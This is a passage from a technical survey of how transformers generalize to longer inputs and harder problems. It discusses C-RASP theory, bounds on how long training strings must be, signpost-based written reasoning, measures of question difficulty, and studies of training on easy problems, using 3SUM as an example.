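| Majority | Yes |
| Checking balanced parentheses | Yes |
| Copying a string with no repeated symbols | Yes, with local positions |
| Parity | No |
| Checking whether the last symbol other than *e* is *b* | No |
| Copying any string | No |
| Adding two numbers | No |

Copying arbitrary strings fails because counts hold too little information. Suppose the first half of a string is 1,000 random bits and the second half has to repeat them. A count over the first half is at most 1,000, so it fits in 10 bits, and a program with 20 such counts carries over only 200 bits. If no symbol repeats within the first half, the program can instead find the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol that followed it.

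### What the idealized learner guarantees

Huang and colleagues define a learner that is given the correct output for every string of up to $n/2$ symbols. Among the transformers that can read $n$ symbols and reproduce these outputs, it picks one whose penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of position-based attention, so the learner favors simple solutions. The effect of position must also be *translation-invariant*, meaning it depends on the distance between two symbols, not on where they are in the string.

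If a C-RASP program computes the target using positions only in local and periodic ways, then there is a length $N_0$ such that, for every $n > N_0$, the transformer chosen at training length $n/2$ is correct on all strings of up to $n$ symbols. The factor of two isn't essential, since the proof only requires the training length to keep growing.

The proof works by elimination. One program of fixed size handles every length, so the lowest penalty never exceeds some fixed value. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty that low, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training strings are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. The restrictions on position keep the number of algorithms finite. Without them, a head could attend to the symbol at any exact distance, and training on strings of 50 symbols would never reveal that a head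 attends to the symbol 80 places back.

Real training differs from the theorem's setting because it uses a sample of strings, and gradient descent may not find the solution with the lowest penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization tends to keep attention between distant positions weak, so the penalty partly reflects real training. Unlike standard transformers, those in the theorem multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length, which counteracts the spreading of softmax weights. The theorem doesn't specify how large $N_0$ is, and it doesn't rule out success at twice the training length on tasks without a program.

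### How well C-RASP predicts experiments

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers succeeded on those for which a program existed and failed on the rest. The researchers also tested 17 *regular languages*, tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading one symbol at a time. The transformers generalized on the 13 for which they found programs and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, had done well on all 17 in earlier work, so the division reflects the architecture rather than the tasks' general difficulty.

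Finding a program or proving that none exists used to require a separate argument for each language. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a procedure that decides, for any regular language, whether a program that doesn't use positions exists. The procedure looks for running totals that stay within fixed limits and uses them to tell apart the states of the machine that recognizes the language. It then looks for further totals, which may depend on the earlier ones. A program exists if the procedure eventually distinguishes all the necessary states, and none exists if new totals stop helping before then. The procedure runs in time polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the machine's states.

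Two of their examples look almost the same. Strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* have a program, but strings built from *ab* and *aabb* do not. In both, a running total that adds 1 for each *a* and subtracts 1 for each *b* returns to zero after every block. In the first language, the total is −1 twice in each *bbaa*, once on the way down and once on the way up. A program can tell these two positions apart by comparing the number of steps so far from 0 to −1 with the number from −1 to −2. For strings of any length, the first count is one higher on the way down, and the two are equal on the way up.

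In the second language, a total of 1 is ambiguous in a similar way, since it occurs in *aabb* both as the total rises and as it falls. But the block *ab* takes the total from 0 to 1 without going on to 2, so the corresponding counts can differ by any amount, and comparing them no longer helps.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the prediction on 125 regular languages, training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. On languages with a program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training range, while on the others it fell quickly. The main results show only the best training run for each language, with settings chosen partly by accuracy on the longest strings, so they are better evidence of what training can produce than of what it typically produces.

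### How long the training strings must be

Even a learner with unlimited computing power may need long strings. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study a learner that sees every labeled string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits. It needs strings just long enough that any two different rules of the allowed complexity disagree on at least one of them. Shorter strings aren't enough for any learner, because two different rules would then fit all the data equally well.

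In the simplest class of C-RASP programs, a rule accepts a string of length $n$ with $k$ ones if

$$a\,k - b\,n - d > 0,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are integers between $-T$ and $T$, and $a$ is positive. Chen and colleagues prove that strings of length of order $T^2$ are enough. For example, "more than 1/2 of the symbols are ones" and "more than 51/101 of the symbols are ones" agree on every string of up to 100 symbols. They first disagree at length 101, on strings with exactly 51 ones. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with $K$ heads, the bound rises to $T^{O(K)}$.

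The required length also depends on which rules the learner considers. Chen and colleagues show that strings of length $2c - 2$ are enough if the target is a machine with $c$ states and the learner looks for the machine with the fewest states. Parity needs two states, so such a learner could learn it from strings of at most two symbols.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two layers. If one could, we could decide whether two programs are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length. We could then also decide whether a program accepts any string at all, which is undecidable for these programs.

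That question is undecidable because C-RASP programs can encode equations. For example, a program can check the multiplication $2 \times 3 = 6$ with a string that starts with two x's, followed by three copies of the pattern

$$z\,z\,y\,\underline{z}\,\underline{z}\,\underline{y}.$$

The string has two x's, three y's and six z's. Comparing counts at each $y$ and $\underline{y}$ ensures that every block of z's has as many symbols as there are x's. Combining such checks gives a program that accepts some string exactly when a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved, in resolving Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

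Every task with a program still has a finite sufficient training length. The theorem means that the largest such length among programs of a given size grows faster than any computable function of that size, so a learner given only the size can't compute a training length that is guaranteed to be sufficient.

A computable bound does exist for transformers that round to a fixed precision both inside and outside attention. Real computers also use finite precision, but the bound is exponential in the size of the transformer. For example, a short program can accept only strings with exactly a million a's, because writing that number takes only 20 binary digits. A program that rejects everything gives the same answer on every other string.

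Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, reduce the number of examples needed by choosing which long strings to include. They write a repeated block once, with the number of repetitions in binary, so a string of a million a's has a very short description. They prove that any two different programs give different outputs on some string whose compressed form is polynomially long. The result covers programs that count without nesting and programs that match fixed-precision transformers. It lowers the bound on the number of examples from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program.

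This helps explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. Parity has a C-RASP program if the number of a's is at most $2k$, because the program can list every even count from 0 to $2k$. Yet transformers fail to generalize on it even at moderate values of $k$. The list has $k + 1$ entries, so the new bound on the number of examples needed is exponential in $k$. Checking for more than $k$ a's takes a program of size only about $\log k$, so the bound is polynomial in $k$, and transformers generalized almost perfectly on this task. The bounds are consistent with the failures on parity, but because they are upper bounds, they don't prove that parity needs exponentially many examples.

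### Longer strings or more strings

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a generalization bound that depends on both the number and the length of the training strings. They consider fixed-precision transformers without position information, which behave like machines that never return to a state they have left. A training string shows how such a machine behaves on long inputs only if the string is long enough to take the machine to its last state.

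Let $C$ be a bound on the number of state changes this takes, and $s$ the number of symbols in the alphabet. In a random string, each new symbol causes a change with probability at least $1/s$ until the last state is reached. With $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error rate on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1} \cdot \frac{B}{N \cdot \Pr[\text{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C]},$$

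where $B$ depends mainly on the sizes of the learned and the target transformer, and $\text{Bin}(K, 1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ independent trials. With two symbols and $C = 10$, the probability in the denominator is about 0.001 for $K = 10$ and 0.59 for $K = 20$. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond that, extra length helps little, because the probability can't exceed 1.

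The theorem assumes a learner that picks at random among all parameter settings that fit the data. Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers by gradient descent on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every letter of a 15-letter alphabet has appeared. When the training strings were longer, the transformers again needed far fewer of them to reach good accuracy at five times the training length. These results include only runs with perfect training accuracy. The theorem's formula can't yet predict how many strings a real model needs, because its constants are enormous at normal precision.

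Earlier experiments on addition show a similar pattern, although addition has no C-RASP program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues recount that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers did generalize to 60 digits, and beyond some point more data made little difference.

### Written reasoning with a fixed alphabet

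A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can read them back and continue from them. Without such steps, it can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and each gate can check whether most of its inputs are 1. Parity and addition are in TC0. Most researchers believe that evaluating nested true-or-false formulas and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements are outside it. For any computation, some transformer can carry it out with written steps, but training on short examples may not find that transformer.

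Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that the guarantee of length generalization doesn't extend as far. If the alphabet is fixed and a C-RASP program chooses every written token, the problem must be in TC0. For a problem outside TC0, some schedule of increasing test lengths makes the idealized learner fail for infinitely many training lengths. This doesn't mean it must fail at, say, twice the training length.

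Written steps still help with problems in TC0, such as parity. The model can alternate between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input, and the last word is the answer. For the input 1101 it writes four words and ends on "odd". Each word depends only on the one before, and knowing when to stop only requires comparing counts, so this procedure has a C-RASP program, even though parity without written steps does not.

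### Signposts and records of changes

Simulating a general computation requires finding a particular memory cell and reading its latest value. Both are hard to do in C-RASP, for the same reasons that it can't copy arbitrary strings or find the last symbol other than *e*. Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem with *signposts*, tokens that each name one cell. The number of signposts grows with the size of the problem, so the alphabet is no longer fixed.

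For the second problem, the model records changes to a cell instead of its values. Suppose a cell starts at 0. If the model writes down each new value, the records "1, 0, 1" and "1, 1, 0" both contain two ones and one zero, but the cell ends at 1 in the first and at 0 in the second. If it records changes, the first sequence has two switches from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, while the second has one of each. Subtracting the number of switches to 0 from the number of switches to 1 gives the current value, wherever in the sequence the changes occurred.

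Kraus and colleagues prove that an idealized learner with both devices can carry any computation to greater lengths. For a given number of memory tapes, the written reasoning is at most a constant factor longer than the computation and its input combined. Training has to start the signposts at random numbers, so a short problem might use signposts 412 to 420. The signposts in a long problem are then familiar, although there are more of them than in any training example. Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but they also have a maximum input length, so a finite set of signposts is enough.

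Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. On parity, recording changes gave accurate answers at twice the training length, while writing the steps in an ordinary way failed. Signposts improved results on nested formulas. On rearrangements of five objects, transformers with signposts generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results further. As in the tests on regular languages, these results come from the best of several runs, chosen using longer problems. It is not yet known how gradient descent could find such solutions reliably.

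Kraus and colleagues also tested three existing language models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with five worked examples in the prompt. Adding numbers as signposts generally improved their answers on formulas and rearrangements, especially on longer problems. The models also gave the final values of variables in code more accurately when comments recorded each variable's old and new value. Someone has to design these formats, and for many real problems it isn't obvious what the memory cells would be or which changes to record.

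## How difficulty is measured and what training on easy problems achieves

In most of the experiments so far, harder problems were larger, with more nodes, digits or steps. The difficulty of questions about science or history usually can't be measured by size in this way. Testing whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones therefore requires another measure of difficulty, and the available measures often give conflicting results.

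### Measures of difficulty

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used seven measures:

- the school grade at which students can usually answer the question
- an expert's rating
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps in a written solution
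- how poorly language models predict the answer after training on similar questions

By each of these measures, models were less accurate on harder questions, so each reflects a real aspect of difficulty. But the correlations between the measures were fairly low, and a question that is hard by one is often easy by another.

Some studies instead measure difficulty by the share of attempts in which one model gets the answer right. This share is noisy when there are few attempts. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 29% chance of succeeding either at most twice or at least six times in eight attempts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that difficulty labels based on 8 to 16 attempts had an agreement of only 0.63 to 0.73, and estimated that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts.

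### A scale built from thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, avoided both human judgment and reliance on a single model. They took the recorded answers of thousands of language models from a public leaderboard and estimated difficulty with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. Its one-parameter version, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$. The probability of a correct answer is

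$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, and when the two are equal the probability is 50%.

| | Question with difficulty 0 | Question with difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model with ability 3 | 95% | 73% |

Fitting the Rasch model estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best explain which models got which questions right. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by number of wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues use only this order, so in practice their measure is close to a failure rate averaged over thousands of models.

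They also tried versions with more parameters per question, such as a ceiling on how often even the best model succeeds. These gave strange results. One version placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale, because a low ceiling explains universal failure as well as high difficulty does. The Rasch ranking barely changed when it was fitted to a random quarter of the models. It also held for two newer models outside the data, whose accuracy fell from the easiest questions to the hardest.

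This order was only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty. The strongest rank correlations (where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship) were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Neither measure is reliable across benchmarks. The correlation with the number of steps was −0.08 on MATH, and the correlation with answer length was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The MATH questions all came from the hardest of its five levels, so the number of steps might still separate easy competition problems from hard ones.

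One of the hardest science questions for models, by this measure, is a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. An error in the answer key could explain an isolated case like this, but Kordi and colleagues found no systematic errors in samples of the hardest questions. On GSM8K, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the hardest tenth.

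### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins. The benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, ARC (school science), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries). Each benchmark has between 756 and 12,032 questions, so its bins have between about 76 and 1,200 each. Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time, and compared each model's accuracy on the other nine bins with its accuracy before fine-tuning.

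The gains were largest on bins next to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, accuracy sometimes fell below the original model's. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, training on the easiest bin helped on neighboring bins, but the benefit was gone by the middle of the scale. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also limited, and on BBH, training on the hardest questions made models worse on easy ones.

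The pattern varied by dataset and model family. Training on ARC barely changed accuracy at any difficulty level. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well across difficulties, while the Llama models showed no gain on most difficulty bins. Larger models were more accurate overall but didn't transfer better.

### Earlier studies that found more transfer

Hase and colleagues had reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They measured success by the *supervision gap recovered*,

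$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}},$$

where each term is accuracy on hard questions, after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. If a model scores 40% without training, 43% after easy training and 44% after hard training, the SGR is 75%.

The main experiments used Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues gave it eight or ten examples in its prompt, trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, or fine-tuned it lightly on 160 examples. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on the hard data.

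A few easy examples seem to draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. The examples do more than show the task format, since trivial questions in the same format gave different results.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained *reward models* on easy problems to score each step of another model's solution. The reward models also helped on hard problems. One method samples many solutions, adds up the scores of those that reach the same final answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total. This beat a simple majority vote, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones.

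Training a model to earn high scores from the reward model helped much less on hard problems than on easy ones. After fine-tuning on easy problems only, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 44.1% of easy test problems and 14.9% of hard ones. Reinforcement learning with the reward model raised those rates to 53.8% and 16.0%, or about 23 more easy problems and three more hard ones on the 500-problem test set. The overall score of 34.0% beat an earlier model trained on all five difficulty levels (33.0%), but that comparison is weak evidence about performance on hard problems.

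The results from choosing among samples are more convincing, and they also hold for programming. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single answer, and 10.7% when a reward model trained on introductory problems selected the best of 16 attempts.

### Why the results differ

Kordi and colleagues think that human measures of difficulty are partly responsible. If school grade is a poor guide to what is hard for a model, a "hard" test set contains many questions that are easy for the model, and the real gap in difficulty between training and testing is small. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their one model-based measure.

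The training methods also differ. Hase and colleagues changed their models very little, while Kordi and colleagues updated every weight in five passes over a narrow set of questions. The models had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, and fine-tuning can damage that ability. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions that the models had written. Similar damage might explain some of the scores that fell below the starting point on other benchmarks, but it doesn't easily explain why the best results were on neighboring bins.

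The studies mostly agree that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widens. Hase and colleagues usually compared broad groups, such as high-school and college questions, but they also found weaker transfer when they widened the gap. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

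Finally, an SGR of 75% can reflect a very small gain, as in the example above, where easy training adds only three points. Kordi and colleagues measure the gain itself. If neither easy nor hard training adds much to a model, the first study can correctly report that easy data is nearly as good as hard data, while Kordi and colleagues correctly report little transfer.

### Larger instances of one task

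The measures of difficulty mostly agree when all the problems follow one procedure and differ in size. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, asked models how quickly someone could finish a task if some steps can happen at the same time. The answer is the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps. If one chain takes 35 minutes and another takes 30, the task takes 35.

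One study measured difficulty by the number of nodes and edges in a problem's graph, and trained Qwen models on 802 problems that each had at most 14 in total. Every training method except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning also improved accuracy on larger problems, and reinforcement learning helped the most. Accuracy still declined as problems grew.

The models had more trouble with changes in a problem's form than with changes in its size. Training on problems written as graphs generally did not improve their performance on the same kind of problem in ordinary language, and sometimes made it worse.

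*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a similar success on the Rubik's Cube, where models trained on cubes scrambled with up to three turns also solved some with four or five. Two correct moves reduce a five-turn scramble to a three-turn one, so the model only has to find those two moves outside its training range.

### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

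Several recent studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in five simulated environments. They divided the tasks into easy and hard by how often a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in eight attempts. The table gives that model's scores on the hard tasks and the SGR calculated from them.

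| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA (answering with a search engine) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

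These gains are also large in absolute terms. Much of what the models learned may have been how to operate the environment, which they could learn about as well from easy tasks as from hard ones. Consistent with this, training in one environment changed the 7-billion-parameter model's average score in the other four by only −3 to +7 points. The smallest SGR is on SearchQA, where success depends more on knowing or finding particular facts.

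A high SGR can also mean that training on hard problems works poorly. In the usual method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of eight attempts succeeds only 8% of the time. *POPE* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model found no correct answer in 32 attempts for more than half the problems in one mathematics dataset. Adding easy problems to the training set mostly sped up progress on the easy ones, but progress on the hard ones often stalled.

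*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that easy and medium problems gave the most reliable gains, while very hard ones could teach models bad habits such as skipping necessary calculations. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found little or no improvement on hard problems, even when models trained on them directly. Hard problems probably still have some training value, though. In the same study, training only on hard problems steadily increased the share of previously unsolvable ones that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* also found that performance on supposedly unlearnable problems improved, at about a third of the normal rate.

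*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 2,000 easy labeled problems with 18,000 harder unlabeled ones. Its method, EasyRL, first trains a model on the labeled problems, then retrains it using its own answers to the harder problems as labels. It accepts an answer when repeated attempts agree, or when they nearly agree and the answer passes a further check. Over three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 32.6% to 40.3%. However, a method that used no labels reached 38.5%, so the easy labels may have contributed little. Agreement is also a risky substitute for a correct label, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

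### What the models had already seen

None of these studies of existing language models controls for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues both acknowledge that the test questions may have been in that text. A model might then recall an answer instead of working it out.

New test questions would solve this problem. But a model that has never seen a particular college physics question has probably read thousands of others with worked solutions during pretraining, so training it on third-grade science and testing it on college physics doesn't test out-of-support prediction. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may only have to draw out what the model learned in pretraining. Problems that nobody can solve have no worked solutions to learn from, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not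 extend to such problems.

Pretraining can affect the results of the two main studies in opposite ways. It can make training on easy problems look as good as training on hard ones, which raises the SGR. It can also leave a model little room to improve by raising its score before fine-tuning, which makes the gains measured by Kordi and colleagues look small.

One way to control for pretraining is to train a model from scratch. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models entirely on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Given 128 attempts, these models sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved any with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved performance on both ranges, so the models extrapolated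 to problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in their training. When the problems for reinforcement learning had only 7 to 10 operations, or had 17 to 20, the models' rewards soon stopped rising. The useful problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, and training on them required correct answers.

Another experiment shows that even a small amount of prior exposure can matter. Pretraining covered problems of every length in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1%, they improved on it, even on problems with 20 operations. The threshold may be different for large models, but it would be very hard to show that less than 1% of a web-scale collection of text is relevant to a hard problem.

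## Which assumptions can hold when problems get harder

One problem can be harder than another because it involves larger numbers or because it needs an idea that the other doesn't. An assumption that lets a network extrapolate correctly to larger numbers may be useless when the harder problem needs a new idea.

The *3SUM* problem can illustrate the main cases. The task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method first sorts the list. For each number, it then puts one pointer at each end of the numbers that follow. If the three numbers total less than zero, it moves the left pointer up, and if they total more, it moves the right pointer down. It stops if the total is zero and goes on to the next number if the pointers meet. The number of steps grows as $n^2$.

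### Five ways to make one problem harder

Suppose a model has learned 3SUM from correctly labeled lists of at most 20 whole numbers between −100 and 100. A harder version could involve:

- Larger quantities. The numbers run up to a million.
- More repetitions of a known step. The list has 10,000 numbers.
- New combinations of known parts. The model has learned to decide whether a zero-sum triple exists and to count such triples. It has also learned to decide whether a triple exists under XOR, which compares binary strings bit by bit instead of adding. Now it has to count the XOR triples.
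- An idea absent from the easy problems. The model has to find a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than $n^2$.
- Higher complexity. Any number of entries may add up to zero, not only three. This version is NP-complete, so a fast exact algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

With larger quantities, linear extrapolation is right in principle, because multiplying a whole list by 1,000 never changes the answer. But most lists of large numbers are not multiples of a training list. In training, any triple that doesn't add up to zero is off by at least 1% of its largest number. A network that treats a sum as zero when it is off by up to 0.5% therefore makes no training errors, but it accepts 1,000,000, −500,000 and −499,999, which add up to 1. An architecture with a learned addition and a fixed comparison with zero could avoid this, but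 only if the addition is nearly exact. A coefficient of 1.0001 instead of 1 can shift the total by 100, an error that would hardly matter in shortest paths.

For longer lists, the natural assumption is that the network repeats the same step. The textbook method moves its pointers at most 171 times for 20 numbers and about 50 million times for 10,000, so one error per million moves would produce about 50 errors on the longer list. An aligned architecture could test every triple at once, but for 10,000 numbers it would have to test about 167 billion.

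Low-rank methods are designed for new combinations, but they can still fail when applied to the final answers. For example, if a list has five zero-sum triples and at least one XOR triple, the known answers are 1 ("yes") for whether a zero-sum triple exists, 5 for how many there are, and 1 for whether an XOR triple exists. A rank-one completion then predicts five XOR triples, whatever the true number is. A model with one part that tests triples and another that counts the successes would give the correct number. Low rank has to hold in a representation that keeps testing and counting separate.

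A network whose computation grows only polynomially with the input can solve the NP-complete version correctly for every list only if P equals NP. Repeating a simple step to check every subset would work, but each number added to the list doubles the number of subsets.

It is hard to know in advance whether a problem needs a new idea or is out of reach. Complexity theorists long assumed that 3SUM takes essentially $n^2$ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted this in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm that takes $O(n^{1.9992})$ steps. In the same month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a set of constraints takes time exponential in $n$. The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than $n$, although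 3-SAT is still NP-complete.

The table gives a judgment on each assumption, partly from the theorems and partly from how the 3SUM versions behave.

| What changes | Straight line | Aligned architecture | Repeated step | Low rank | Length-independent program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger quantities | Yes, if training covers every direction | Yes, if the learned addition is nearly exact | Yes, digit by digit | Up to one data width | Probably only with written steps |
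| More repetitions | No, the number of inputs changes | Yes, if the aggregation works at any length | Yes, if errors don't build up | Up to one data width, if only length matters | Yes, if counting is enough |
| New combinations | No, the directions are new | Yes, if each part has its own module | Yes, if only the order of steps changes | Yes, if no feature is missing | Yes, if one short program covers them all |
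| New idea | No | Only if the designer builds it in | Only if it is a chain of known steps | No, a feature is missing | Only if the simplest program for easy problems contains it |
| Higher complexity | No | Approximate answers only | Yes, but with far too many steps | No | Only with far too many written steps |

### A new idea as a missing feature

The low-rank assumption fails when a hard problem needs a new idea, even with unlimited data from easy problems. Consider a table in which each row is a problem, each column is a candidate solution, and each entry is how good that solution is for that problem. People can judge any solution to an easy problem, and they can see that routine solutions fail on hard ones. The missing entries are those for unusual solutions to hard problems.

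Give each problem two features, $r$ for how much routine work it needs and $s$ for how much it needs the new idea. Let $q$ and $t$ measure how much of each a solution supplies. The entry is then

$$r\,q + s\,t.$$

Suppose no easy problem needs the idea and no routine solution contains it. Then $s$ is zero in the top rows and $t$ is zero in the left columns, so the product $st$ is zero in all three observed blocks. Doubling $s$ for every hard problem changes only the missing block, so the observed data are consistent with infinitely many completions.

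The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues shows which step breaks. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the true features of the familiar and new rows, $B_1$ and $B_2$ those of the columns, and let hats mark the learned versions. The error on the missing block is

$$A_2(B_2 - \hat B_2)^\top + (A_2 - \hat A_2)B_2^\top - (A_2 - \hat A_2)(B_2 - \hat B_2)^\top.$$

The training data pair $A_1$ with $B_2$ and $A_2$ with $B_1$, but never $A_2$ with $B_2$. The covariance condition rules out features that appear only in the new rows or columns, so the proof can replace $A_2$ with $A_1$ in the first term and $B_2$ with $B_1$ in the second. The training error then bounds both terms. With a new idea, $A_2$ has a column of $s$ values where $A_1$ has only zeros, so replacing $A_2$ with $A_1$ discards the part of the error that matters.

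Traces of the idea in the easy problems would make the completion unique, but it could still be inaccurate. If $s$ and $t$ are 1% as large in the fully observed block as in the missing one, their product is a ten-thousandth as large there, and small labeling errors would hide it.

The 3SUM algorithm is a real example of this. Its core step computes selected entries of the product of an $N \times D$ matrix and a $D \times N$ matrix, with $D$ much smaller than $N$. Computing the whole product takes at least $N^2$ operations because it has $N^2$ entries. If only $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ entries are needed, one can start from a fast multiplication algorithm, which applies a small algebraic identity recursively, and try to skip the operations used only for the other entries. The table records whether each combination takes fewer than $N^2$ operations.

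| Identity | Compute every entry | Skip what the wanted entries don't need |
|---|---|---|
| Coppersmith–Winograd | No saving | No saving found |
| Schönhage | No saving | ? |

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with the Coppersmith–Winograd identities, without success. If "no saving" counts as zero, the completion formula gives zero for the missing entry, but the true entry is a saving by a factor of about $D^{0.063}$. Schönhage's identity is sparse, and many wanted entries share the operations that remain. These properties can't bring the number of operations below $N^2$ when every entry is wanted, so they don't show up in the first column.

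Timing the finished algorithm on ordinary lists would not have revealed its advantage either. For a million numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is about 1% smaller than $n^2$, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the algorithm's constant factors as enormous. Even ignoring those factors, the list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers before the algorithm halved the number of steps.

### Harder by an amount already seen

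Bilinear transduction, which predicts from an anchor and the input's difference from that anchor, has a similar limit. Netanyahu and colleagues require that inputs can be subtracted and that the difference between the hard problem and its anchor is close to a difference between two easy problems.

Length can satisfy this. Suppose the model has to predict how many steps the textbook method takes, and the training lists have between 5 and 20 numbers. If differences in length are measured as ratios, training already includes pairs in which one list is twice as long as the other. The step count is also close to rank one, because it grows roughly with the square of the length and $(x'r)^2 = x'^2 r^2$, where $x'$ is the anchor's length and $r$ is the ratio. The largest ratio in training is 4, so predictions can reach lists of 80 numbers. They can't reach a list of 10,000, which is 500 times as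 long as the longest anchor.

We can add a coordinate that is 0 for every easy problem and 1 for a problem that needs the new idea. Any two easy problems differ by 0 in this coordinate, while the hard problem differs from every anchor by 1, so no anchor qualifies unless the method's tolerance for unfamiliar differences, $\rho$, is at least 1. With a tolerance that large, the method would make a prediction, but the network that processes differences would receive an input unlike any it was trained on.

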